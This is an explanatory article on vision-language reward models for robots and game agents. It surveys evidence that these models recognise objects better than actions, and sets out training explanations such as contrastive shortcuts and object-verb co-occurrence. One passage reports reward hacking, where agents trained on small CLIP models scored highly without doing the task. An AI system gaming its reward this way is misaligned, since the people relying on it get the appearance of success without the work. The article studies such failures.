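# Object bias and action recognition in vision-language reward models for embodied agents

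## What does a vision-language reward model measure?

A vision-language reward model takes camera images of a robot or a game agent, together with a written instruction, and returns a score for how well the behaviour fits the instruction. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent towards behaviour that scores highly. In one test on a real robot arm, the instruction was to pull a drawer out. The gripper went for the handle, failed to grasp it and collapsed to one side, and the drawer stayed shut. The reward model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave the attempt 5 out of 5, the score for a perfectly completed task.

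Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report this case in *RoboReward*, along with the opposite one. In another attempt, the arm did pull the drawer open, but the same model gave it 2 out of 5. They also asked the model to describe the first video in detail. It described the scene correctly, including the red panel behind the handle and a can of green beans in the background. But the description also included the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box along, neither of which the video clearly shows.

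### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a reward function returns a number. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, written π. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

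where r with an index t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The instruction appears nowhere in this sum. An agent may well receive "open the drawer" as an input, but during this training only the rewards settle what counts as having done it.

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) note that many of reinforcement learning's biggest successes came in domains with an obvious reward, such as a win, a change in score or the distance to a set position. A goal like "build a house" is much harder to express in code, even in a simulator where the program can read every variable. A real robot provides only sensor data, so roboticists either label attempts by hand or write a reward function and tune it by trial and error. Lee and colleagues call the resulting functions brittle.

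Each task also needs a new reward function. A function for putting a bowl on a plate might combine the distance between the two with a check that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open, but none of this would help with a drawer. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that replace such functions with an evaluator built on a large pretrained model. In the general case, the evaluator takes the task as an input.

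### Two families of reward model

The older family consists of encoder-based rewards. Its standard component is CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) from 2021 with two parts: one turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other does the same for a sentence. Both embeddings have the same length, so one can treat them as arrows in the same space and measure the angle between them. With **v** for the embedding of the current image and **l** for that of the instruction, the reward in state s is the cosine of that angle:

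$$R(s) = \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{l}) = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{l}}{\|\mathbf{v}\| \, \|\mathbf{l}\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Contrastive training makes the angles meaningful. The developers feed the two encoders many captioned images, and training turns each image's arrow towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. The encoders learn whatever helps match pictures with captions, but they aren't directly trained to judge whether an action took place.

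Two papers from 2023 showed that this number could serve as the whole reward without further training CLIP. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tried eight poses on a simulated humanoid, each from one short prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater watched 100 trajectories per task and counted one as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that hands on hips and crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to separate them, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

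Success depended on the model, the graphics and the camera position. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced any kneeling. Even with a suitable model, the success rate was only 36% with the simulator's original graphics. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The paper also tested a correction to the score that used a second prompt for the neutral scene. In the companion article *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) mention that preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, where the agent scores highly without doing the intended task. This behaviour disappeared with larger models.

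Baumli and colleagues turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compared the image with the instruction and with a set of rival goals, and converted the similarities into a probability:

$$p = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{l} / \tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{l}' / \tau)}$$

The sum runs over all the goals in the set, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the probability favours the best match. The agent received 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, agents learned to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. The choice of goals in the set matters a good deal, because if none of the other goals involves the same object, an image can exceed the threshold just by showing that object, whatever the agent did with it.

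In the same study's phone tasks, agents trained with the prompt "Open [app]" performed worse than those trained with "Screenshot of [app] on Android". Baumli and colleagues attributed this to CLIP's training captions, which made a description of the successful state more useful than an action verb.

The second family is generative reward models. Developers start with a VLM that answers questions about pictures and usually train it further on robot videos, so that it takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) builds its reward model on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, using a dataset of more than a million trajectories. The model outputs a progress score and a success score for each frame. The progress score runs from 0 to 1. For an expert demonstration of T frames, its training target at frame t is t/T, so the target halfway through is 0.5.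 The success score has a target of 0 on every frame except the last, where it is 1.

The label t/T measures elapsed time, which matches progress on the task as long as the demonstration goes smoothly. To make the score depend on the instruction as well, Robometer pairs some videos with the instruction for a different task and sets the progress target to zero for every frame.

Lee and colleagues' RoboReward model scores each attempt once, at the end, from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (all requirements satisfied). In three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure score did significantly worse. Graded scores help because most early attempts fail, and scoring them all 0 gives the algorithm little to learn from. However, graded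 scoring also creates more opportunities to reward behaviour that merely resembles progress.

A progress score of 0.8 means the drawer is most of the way out, while a success score of 0.8 means it is probably open. The survey of 114 methods also covers models that output a preference between two attempts or a policy's expected future return. All four kinds of output are called rewards.

### Presence, state and motion

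A vision-language reward model's score could respond to three things in the images: the presence of an object (there is a drawer), the object's state (the drawer is ten centimetres open), or motion over time (the drawer slides outwards). The instruction "open the drawer" involves all three, and they occur together in a successful demonstration, so it is hard to tell from a high score on a successful video which of them produced it.

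A single frame can show which objects are present and what state they are in, but not the direction of motion. Halfway through, a film of someone opening a drawer may show the same frame as a film of someone closing it. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) study such pairs of temporally opposite actions, including opening and closing a door and folding and unfolding paper. They extracted features from individual frames with DINOv2, an image model, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the actions in each pair. One frame from the start or end of the clip gave decent accuracy, since it sometimes shows the state before or after the action, but the full set of frames did much better. Accuracy kept rising up to about 16 frames.

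Using many frames doesn't help if the model discards their order. When Bagad and Zisserman averaged the frame features, accuracy was noticeably lower than when they kept the features in sequence. This is unsurprising because the average of a set of frames is the same whether the video runs forwards or backwards, so videos of something opening and closing can have nearly the same average vector.

Encoder-based rewards differ on exactly this point. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, set two designs side by side. LIV matches the instruction with the final frame of a video and scores cos(**v**, **l**), as plain CLIP does. DecisionNCE takes an earlier frame i and a later frame j and scores the difference between them:

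$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{l})$$

LIV scores a state, whereas DecisionNCE scores the change between two frames. DecisionNCE subtracts one frame's embedding from the other's, so swapping the frames flips the sign of the score, and anything that contributes equally to both embeddings, such as an untouched drawer, cancels out. Zhang and colleagues object that both designs still assume that a video moves steadily towards its goal. Real recordings of human actions often stop early or continue into something irrelevant.

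None of this matters much for many instructions, because the task is to reach an end state. If a drawer was shut at the start and is open in the last frame, how it was opened matters little. Rocamonde and colleagues restricted themselves to tasks of this kind, including the humanoid poses, and left video encoders to future work. RoboReward's scores also depend only on the final state.

The final frame can show that the robot achieved a goal only if the goal was not already met at the start. A drawer that was open all along produces the same last frame as one the robot opened, so when Lee and colleagues generated alternative instructions for existing videos, they ruled out any goal that the opening scene already satisfied. Some instructions have no distinctive end state. A bottle looks much the same after shaking as before. The final frame must also show the detail that determines whether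 the task succeeded. In another of the RoboReward tests, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with both objects in the right part of the picture but the monkey apparently still in the gripper above the towel.

### Right and wrong objects, right and wrong actions

An instruction like "open the middle drawer" names an object and an action, and a robot can get either of them wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used this task in a simulator that measures each drawer's position. Success there means opening the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts out partly open, and if the robot fails at the middle one but pulls the upper one more than 20 millimetres further, they record a wrong-object failure. Crossing object with action gives four cases:

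| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Right object** | The robot opens the middle drawer: the instruction is fulfilled | The robot touches the middle drawer's handle and leaves the drawer shut: a wrong-action execution |
| **Wrong object** | The robot opens the upper drawer: a wrong-object execution | The robot pushes the upper drawer shut: both are wrong |

Object bias is the tendency of a score to depend more on which objects are visible than on what the robot does to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives 0.9 to a video of the robot opening the named drawer as instructed, 0.8 to one where it only touches the handle, and 0.3 to one with another piece of furniture in place of the drawer. Changing the action lowers the score by 0.1 and changing the object lowers it by 0.6, so the score depends mostly on the object. A model with the opposite error gives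 a low score for touching the right handle and a high one for opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues show an example in which Robometer scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle drawer.

That example swaps the furniture deliberately, because in the simulated scene both drawers are in the picture whatever the robot does. A score that responded only to an object's presence would therefore be the same in all four cells of the table, and would seem not to depend on either the object or the action. Its dependence on the object appears only when the named object leaves the picture or the instruction names something that was never there.

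The remaining two terms describe errors in the reward, whatever their cause. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "false positive" for reward given to behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction, and "false negative" for reward withheld from behaviour that does. In the table, false negatives can occur only in the top-left cell, and false positives only in the other cells. The paper's formal definition counts any reward between 0 and 1 for a failed attempt as a false positive. This is strict for progress scores, which are meant to give partial credit, for example for pulling a drawer halfway out. With graded scores, the errors that matter most are failed attempts that score close to successful ones.

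By these definitions, the shut drawer that scored 5 out of 5 is a false positive, in the top right cell, and the open drawer that scored 2 out of 5 is a false negative. Neither proves object bias. The first video showed the handle, but it also showed an arm moving towards it, much as an arm does just before opening a drawer, and the model's description of the video included that movement. A model that responds to either the handle or the arm's approach would give this video a high score.

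## Do vision-language models recognise objects better than actions?

Vision-language models recognise objects better than actions on most direct tests. In these tests, researchers change either the action or an object in a picture or its description, and check whether the model detects the change. Image and video models from before about 2024 usually detected a changed object more often than a changed action, and on some tests of actions they did no better than chance. The evidence on the large generative models of 2025 is less direct. They score well below people on questions about how someone performs an action, but those questions also cover hands, tools and parts of objects.

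These tests measure general vision-language models and do not involve rewards. A reward model built on one of these models may have the same weaknesses, or further training may remove them.

### Still images

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduces SVO-Probes, a test that uses photographs and is named after subject, verb and object. Each sentence has a picture that matches it and others that differ in only one of those three parts. If the sentence describes a girl lying on grass, a wrong picture might show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass or a girl lying on a beach. The model labels each pair of sentence and picture as a match or a mismatch, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The set covers 421 verbs and has more than 48,000 pairs.

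The models were small by current standards. All of them did worst on verbs, better on subjects and best on objects, however common the examples were in the training data. The main model scored 64.3% overall. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (Beňová, Košecká and colleagues, 2024) quotes its results for verbs alone. It accepted 93.8% of the matching pictures but rejected only 27.8% of those that showed the wrong action. The average, 60.8%, doesn't show this imbalance. In a reward model, each wrong picture accepted as a match would be a false positive.

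Models didn't do well on objects in every test, though. Hendricks and Nematzadeh also ran the main model on FOIL, an older test that replaces one noun in a caption with a similar one, such as "dog" with "cat". The model accepted 99.0% of the correct captions but rejected only 11.8% of the altered ones. Unfamiliar pictures explain part of this, since a version trained on the photo collection that FOIL uses rejected 49.0%, which is still poor. How much better models do on objects seems to depend on how different the substitute is. Telling apart two drawers in the same cabinet is more like telling a dog from a cat than telling grass from a beach.

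### Opposite actions and reversed videos

Photographs can't test whether a model recognises the direction of a movement. In *PAXION*, Wang, Blume and colleagues (2023) built a video test called ActionBench from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings, and Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of short clips of people handling everyday things.

ActionBench has three tasks, each a choice between two options. In the antonym task, the model gets a clip of a falling book and chooses between "Book falling like a rock" and "Book rising like a rock". In the reversal task, it gets one caption and chooses between the original clip and the same clip played backwards. The object task is a control in which the wrong caption names a random other object, such as a cellphone instead of the book. The table gives accuracy on the two action tasks in per cent, where guessing gives 50%.

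| | Antonyms, Ego4D | Reversal, Ego4D | Antonyms, SSv2 | Reversal, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 58.8 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| CLIP-ViP | 49.3 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 53.6 |
| Singularity | 47.0 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| Humans | 92.0 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 |

The models performed close to chance, apart from CLIP-ViP's 70.2% on SSv2 antonyms. All three did far better on the object task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly biased towards objects and use object recognition as a shortcut.

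The comparison isn't quite fair to verbs. A random object usually looks nothing like the right one, but an antonym is about the hardest verb to choose, because the book, the hand and the path of the movement stay the same and only the direction changes. A fairer test would replace the book with something that looks like a book. Even without the comparison, the antonym results matter, because a model that scores 50% extracts no usable information from the video about whether the book is rising or falling. A reward built on that model would not distinguish opening a drawer from closing it.

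*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Truly Understand Hand-Object Interactions?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model of that generation did better. LaViLa, which was trained on first-person video, scored 79.9% on the antonym task without any special training for it. Wang and colleagues had used the object task to check that unfamiliar footage didn't fully explain the poor antonym scores, but LaViLa's result suggests that it did partly explain them.

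### Verbs against nouns in first-person video

Xu and colleagues also made a more even comparison using EgoHOIBench, a test with 29,651 Ego4D clips of people using their hands. Each clip comes with its correct caption, ten captions with a different verb and ten with a different noun. A language model was told to write the wrong captions using words with clearly different meanings, and the researchers used a dictionary to remove synonyms. The model being tested has to pick the correct caption from eleven, once against the changed verbs and once against the changed nouns. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time on each task and 0.8% of the time on both.

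| Accuracy (%) | Verb | Noun | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoVLP | 40.3 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| EgoVLPv2 | 36.1 | 63.4 | 26.4 |
| LaViLa | 46.6 | 74.3 | 36.9 |

These models date from 2022 and 2023. They recognise actions four to five times as often as guessing would, but all three score 27 or 28 points lower when the verb changes instead of the noun.

To see where the difference comes from, Xu and colleagues looked at the embeddings. For each of several verbs, they collected 150 captions that used the verb with different nouns, such as picking apples, picking clothes and picking books, along with the matching videos. They then did the same for nouns, varying the verbs. In a two-dimensional plot of LaViLa's embeddings, captions and videos that shared a noun formed tight clusters, while those that shared a verb were more spread out. EgoVLP showed a similar pattern. The plot is consistent with the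 scores in the table, but it is better as an illustration than as a measurement because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances.

Another of their experiments suggests that the video embeddings contain a good deal of information about the action. On EPIC-Kitchens-100, a collection of kitchen videos labelled with 97 verbs and 300 nouns, they first used LaViLa to give each video the label whose text embedding was closest to the video's. This got 11.7% of the verbs and 39.8% of the nouns right. They then trained a linear classifier on the same frozen video embeddings, which raised accuracy to 59.1% on verbs but only to 41.5% on nouns.

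The verb and noun scores aren't directly comparable, since there are fewer verbs to choose from and a trained classifier can also learn which verbs are common. Even so, a fivefold increase is hard to explain unless the video embedding contained much information about the action that the comparison with text missed. Encoder-based rewards consist of that comparison, so a video's embedding can contain the information that the drawer is closing and the video can still receive a high similarity to "open the drawer".

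### Newer models

Models trained to match video with text still had trouble with verbs in 2026. *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on cooking videos. The verb task of its benchmark, InstrAct Bench, pairs each of 2,000 videos with ten captions that mention the same objects but different actions, such as whisking eggs and cracking eggs. The models scored between 7.2% and 18.4%, while guessing gives 10%. PerceptionLM, from 2025, scored 16.5%, slightly less than the older CLIP-ViP, which had extra training on cooking clips.

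In a second task, the wrong captions describe the same actions in a different order, as in "whisk it and then crack the egg". With three or four captions to choose from, random guessing would score between 25% and 33%. Six of the seven models scored between 23.7% and 33.6%, and the oldest, MIL-NCE, scored 5.1%. A score that far below chance means that something about the wrong captions made MIL-NCE more likely to choose them.

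The benchmark has no matching test for nouns, so it can't show that objects are easier to recognise than actions. Its captions come from what people said in the videos, which often doesn't match what is on screen at that moment, so the highest achievable score is unknown. It can't be very low, because one model reached 45.1% on the verb task after Yang and colleagues trained it on captions with altered verbs and order.

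The models did much better on unaltered captions. Yang and colleagues sorted 16,326 clips into 120 groups, each with one main object in common, and tested how well the models matched clips and captions within a group. The best existing model, VideoPrism, ranked the right match first 30.7% of the time on average, compared with about 0.7% for guessing. Unaltered captions within a group can differ in the tool or the second ingredient as well as the verb, so a model can distinguish egg videos well even if it is poor at recognising whisking.

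*Beyond Description* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents CFG-Bench, a benchmark for large generative models. It has 1,368 videos, mostly of everyday activities, with questions about what a robot would need to know to repeat what it saw. One set of multiple-choice questions covers physical details: which hand someone used, which part of the object they held, how they gripped it, and the direction and speed of their movement. Another set covers the order of events. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%.

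| Accuracy (%) | Physical details | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.0 | 43.3 |

Robometer is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, though its training on robot videos may have changed the base model's abilities considerably. GPT-5 received one frame per second, while the other two models received four. This put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, but probably a small one. When Liu and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's frame rate from one per second to four, its score rose by 2.4 points on physical details and 4.2 on the order of events. Raising the rate to eight added almost nothing.

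These scores are not a good measure of object bias. The questions about physical details cover both objects and motions, so a wrong answer may concern either. Liu and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer without the video or from a single frame, which made the benchmark harder than an ordinary sample of questions would be. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The results do show that the strong general models of late 2025 made many mistakes about the details of actions that people got right, but they don't show how the same models would do on ActionBench's falling and rising books.

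Another part of CFG-Bench may be more relevant to rewards. It consists of open-ended questions that assume something false about the video, and an answer that accepts the false assumption scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on 517 of 1,328 such questions about physical interactions. When Liu and colleagues added a hint that the question might contain a false premise, the number fell to 151. So in most of the failures, the model could detect the mismatch but did so only when given the hint.

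An instruction to a reward model also names an action that may not have happened. One possible explanation for the grasp that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described in the video of the closed drawer is that the model relied on the instruction, which would be a different problem from failing to see the action.

### Guessing the action from the objects

Video models often get high marks on standard action-recognition datasets, which seems to contradict the results above. But many of those datasets don't require a model to recognise actions. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, measured how far one can get with a list of objects. They call their method UTD. Let φ be a representation that keeps only one kind of information about a video, such as the visible objects. The dataset's bias towards φ is the best accuracy that any model γ can reach with φ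 alone:

$$M(D, \phi) = \max_{\gamma_\phi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} M(v_n, \gamma_\phi)$$

D is the dataset, N is the number of videos, and the term inside the sum is 1 if the model classifies video n correctly and 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every model, so one strong model served as a stand-in. A VLM described eight frames of each video, and a language model reduced the descriptions to a list of objects or a list of verbs. A text-embedding model then picked the action label closest to that list without seeing the video.

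| Accuracy (%) | Full description | Objects only | Verbs only | Objects only, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 50.8 | 80.3 |
| Kinetics-400 | 48.0 | 45.9 | 24.8 | 60.7 |
| Moments in Time | 22.6 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 27.8 |
| SSv2 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 13.6 |

On Kinetics-400, which has 400 action classes, the object list alone did nearly as well as the full description and almost twice as well as the verbs. This is not so surprising, because many labels are like "playing piano", where only the object identifies the class. The last column shows the results when a linear classifier could also learn from the dataset's training videos. It can then use coincidences, such as the mirrors and flowers that tend to appear in videos of people applying makeup.

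The verb column probably understates what actions can contribute, because the verbs come from descriptions of still frames. The object column matters more here. Shvetsova and colleagues counted a video as object-biased if nine versions of their classifier all got it right from the objects. This applied to 73% of test videos in UCF101 and 55% in Kinetics-400, but only 7% in SSv2, whose creators designed it to avoid this bias.

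They then removed the videos that the object lists could reliably solve and tested real video models on the rest. One model's score fell from 85.0% to 71.9% on Kinetics-400 and from 57.1% to 54.7% on SSv2. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since removing easy videos lowers any model's score. The model still scored 71.9% on the remaining Kinetics-400 videos, so it also used information other than which objects were present, although this could be posture or scenery as easily as motion.

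High accuracy on a dataset like Kinetics-400 is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises actions. The objection applies much less to SVO-Probes, ActionBench and EgoHOIBench, because their verb tests keep the object the same, so it can't reveal the answer. Object cues also explain how a model can do well on popular benchmarks but fail to tell a falling book from a rising one.

### Are verbs just vaguer?

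More than one verb can fit the same picture, whereas nouns such as "dog" and "cat" don't overlap in this way. Someone jogging through a forest is also running, and someone lying on a sofa may be resting. If a test counts "running" as wrong for a picture of a jogger, a model can lose points on verbs for a sensible answer. Beňová and colleagues make this criticism of SVO-Probes and similar tests, where some of the pairs labelled wrong are acceptable. Hendricks and Nematzadeh tried to prevent this by having three people check which pictures fitted each sentence and keeping a pair only if at least two agreed.

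Beňová and colleagues instead hid the verb in a correct caption, showed the model the picture and asked it to fill in the gap. An answer counted as right if any form of the verb was among the model's first five guesses. Four models similar to those in the SVO-Probes study got about 74%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models understand verbs better than the matching tests suggest.

The picture contributed surprisingly little, however. Hiding the person or thing performing the action lowered accuracy by around 2.7%, and hiding the entire picture lowered it by only about 13%. Most of the right answers were evidently available from the caption, because only a limited number of verbs fit a sentence about a girl on grass. Knowing which verbs fit a sentence is of little use to a reward model, which is given the verb in the instruction and has to check whether the action happened.

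Human scores are a better way to tell vague labels from poor recognition. On ActionBench's antonym task, people got 92% on Ego4D and 96% on SSv2, so unclear verbs can explain only a few points of the models' shortfall from a perfect score. The sample was only 50 examples per task, and the researchers answered the questions themselves, but no plausible correction would bring the human scores down to the models' level. The reversal task on Ego4D is harder to interpret. People scored only 78% there, perhaps because actions like wiping a table look much the same in both directions.

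The objection applies more strongly to EgoHOIBench. A language model wrote its wrong captions from the original caption, without the video, so a randomly chosen verb such as "holds" or "touches" could also be true of a clip in which someone shakes a frying pan. A randomly chosen noun is less likely to be true by accident. Some of the 27- or 28-point gap between verbs and nouns may therefore come from the captions, but it is hard to say how much without human scores on the same clips.

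## Why does training favour the object over the action?

Training favours the object mainly because recognising it is usually enough to get the right answer, and because it is easier to learn than the action. In action recognition, controlled experiments on small video datasets support both explanations. Robot reward models have a further problem, because nearly all the attempts in their training data succeed. Experiments show that this makes rewards less accurate, but the claim that it causes object bias in particular is only an inference. There is less evidence that models favour objects because they receive too few frames or average them.

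### When the noun is enough

In contrastive training, a model learns to match each video with its own caption among all the captions in a batch. The loss for one video is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(s_j)}$$

where B is the number of captions, s with an index j is the similarity between the video and caption j divided by the temperature, and caption 1 is the correct one.

A simplified case shows what this loss requires. Suppose a caption's score is a if its noun matches the video, plus b if its verb matches. The video shows someone opening a drawer, the batch has 64 captions, and all 63 wrong ones differ in both noun and verb, like "picks an egg". The correct caption scores a + b and the others score 0, so

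$$L = \log\left(1 + 63e^{-(a+b)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the sum of a and b. A model with a = 10 and b = 0 can't recognise any actions, but its loss is about 0.003, compared with 4.16 for a model that has learned nothing. Learning actions would barely reduce its loss further.

Now add the caption "closes a drawer". It shares the noun, so it scores a, and the loss becomes

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-b} + 63e^{-(a+b)}\right)$$

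With the same a and b, the loss is now about 0.69, or log 2, because the model gives the two drawer captions equal probability. Raising b reduces the loss about 350 times as fast as raising a, so nearly all the gradient is on the verb.

Real scores don't split neatly into a noun part and a verb part, and real captions have more than two informative words. But the calculation shows that whether a model needs the verb depends on the other captions in the batch. In *Verbs in Action*, Momeni, Caron and colleagues (2023) argue that existing datasets are unlikely to contain many captions with a similar context but a different verb, so a model can do the task while making little use of verbs. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about word order and relations, even for very large batches.

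Wrong captions that share a video's noun have some effect even when they are rare. In the simplified case, if one video in 100 comes with such a caption, the average gradient on b rises from about 0.003 to 0.008. Models should therefore learn verbs slowly rather than not at all, which fits their above-chance verb scores on EgoHOIBench.

Some training methods even count the hard caption as correct. Xu and colleagues point out that EgoNCE, the loss used to train EgoVLP and EgoVLPv2, counts any caption that shares a noun or a verb with the video's own caption as correct, so a video of someone opening a drawer matches "closes a drawer". This can't be the main cause of the bias, though, because LaViLa uses the ordinary loss and has nearly the same gap between verbs and nouns.

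Experiments with artificial cues confirm that an easy feature can crowd out others. Chen (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built image datasets with competing features and found that a few bits of easily learned information could suppress or even prevent the learning of other features. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) traces part of the problem to how matching and non-matching pairs are chosen, which affects what features a model learns. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) reports that planting a unique shortcut in each image-caption training pair reduced one model's performance to zero, even though the images and captions still had plenty of other information in common.

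The simplified case also assumes that a model can raise b as soon as doing so reduces the loss. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, found an exception for "left of" and "right of". They trained CLIP models from scratch and put each example's exact left-right counterpart in the same batch. Accuracy was between 47% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The way encoders summarise an image may be part of the reason. In controlled pictures of two objects, the features of individual image patches showed which object was on which side. For nine of ten existing encoders, the single vector made from those patches no longer showed this. The test measured position rather than action, and LaViLa's video embeddings did contain a good deal of information about actions. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that adding hard captions will always be enough.

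### What captions leave out

A batch can contain the caption "closes a drawer" only if somebody wrote it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people leave out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. They estimate that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large web dataset, express a relation in time, such as before or after an event. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

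More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of CLIP with different model and dataset sizes, and found that larger scale didn't improve their ability to choose between "before" and "after" captions. Captions leave out relations in time partly because the people writing them aren't asked to include them. With the instructions used for COCO, a standard captioning dataset, 2 out of 100 captions expressed such a relation, compared with 44 when the instructions asked for one.

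This evidence is about the order of events. It may help explain why models have trouble with before and after, but it is less useful for explaining why they confuse whisking with cracking, because captions often include ordinary verbs.

### Objects are easier to learn

The contrastive argument explains why a model can reach a low loss without learning verbs, but not why it neglects verbs instead of nouns. In the simplified case, a = 0 and b = 10 would give the same low loss as a = 10 and b = 0. If a and b grew at the same rate, the model would learn both.

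In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether objects are easier to learn than verbs. They chose ten verbs (including moving something up and moving something down) and ten objects (including a ball, a coin and a spoon) from Sth-com, a dataset based on SSv2, and made a balanced set that included all 100 combinations. They then trained a video network on 2,555 clips, with one classifier for verbs and another for objects, and tested it on 260 other clips.

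The network learned objects much faster than verbs and reached a higher accuracy on objects. The gap can't come from uneven combinations of objects and verbs, because the dataset was balanced, or from earlier training on captioned photographs, because the network started from random weights.

However, the size of the difference depends on the choice of words. Some of the verbs were very similar, such as "moving something closer to something" and "moving something and something closer to each other", whereas a ball looks nothing like a book. Objects are probably still easier in most other datasets, because one frame is often enough to recognise an object but rarely enough to recognise a movement.

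### When verbs and objects come in pairs

In ordinary data, knowing the object also makes the verb much easier to guess. Ahn and colleagues created an extreme case of this with four objects (book, remote, glass and bottle) and four verbs (moving up, moving down, and pushing in either direction). In the training set, each verb appeared with only one object, in 40 clips per pair. They tested CLIP, adapted for video, on new clips of the same pairs and on clips that broke the pairing, such as a book moving up if every book in training had moved down.

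On the broken pairs, CLIP still recognised objects with high accuracy, but its verb accuracy fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. A model that always named the verb it had seen with the object in training would score 0%, because that verb is always wrong on these clips. CLIP's below-chance score therefore suggests that it often chose verbs this way. A network trained from random weights showed the same pattern, so the shortcut doesn't depend on CLIP's pretraining.

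Because the training clips paired objects and verbs consistently, a model could just as well have learned the movements and used them to guess the objects. Object accuracy would then have collapsed on the broken pairs, but it stayed high. The model most likely used objects to guess verbs because objects are easier to learn. This is the most direct evidence on the cause of the bias, although 160 training clips with perfect pairing are far from typical.

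In larger datasets, verbs and objects are less tightly paired, but most combinations are still missing. Sth-com has 161 verbs and 248 objects, but only 12.8% of the possible pairs occur. In a dataset that Ahn and colleagues made from EPIC-Kitchens-100, the figure is 7.5%.

One study trained an existing method, C2C, on Sth-com and examined its errors on verb-object pairs that were absent from training. With CLIP as the underlying model, the share of these errors that named a pair from the training set, called false seen prediction, rose from 53% to 63% during training. False co-occurrence prediction, which counts only errors that named a frequent training pair, rose from 26% to 29%. A pair is frequent if its number of clips is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Most of the errors that named training pairs had the right object and the wrong verb.

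A third measure, the compositional gap, compares the accuracy on whole pairs with what one would expect if verb and object errors were independent:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pair}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{verb}} \times \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{object}}$$

The gap was +3.2 percentage points on pairs from training and −0.4 on new ones. This fits a model that has memorised pairs, but −0.4 is too small to mean much on its own. The other two measures don't prove a shortcut either, because a model that gets the object right and the verb wrong will often answer with a common pair, whatever caused the mistake.

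The individual errors are more convincing. Closing a drawer was one of the missing pairs, and C2C got 69% of those clips wrong. In about half of those errors, it answered "opening a drawer", and opening was the verb most often paired with drawers in training.

In the kitchen dataset, the model made similar errors in both directions. Training included taking a knife but not putting one down, and when the model misclassified putting a knife down, it most often called it taking. For plates, training included putting but not taking, and the most common error was the reverse. If taking were simply easier to recognise than putting, the model would have made the same error with both objects.

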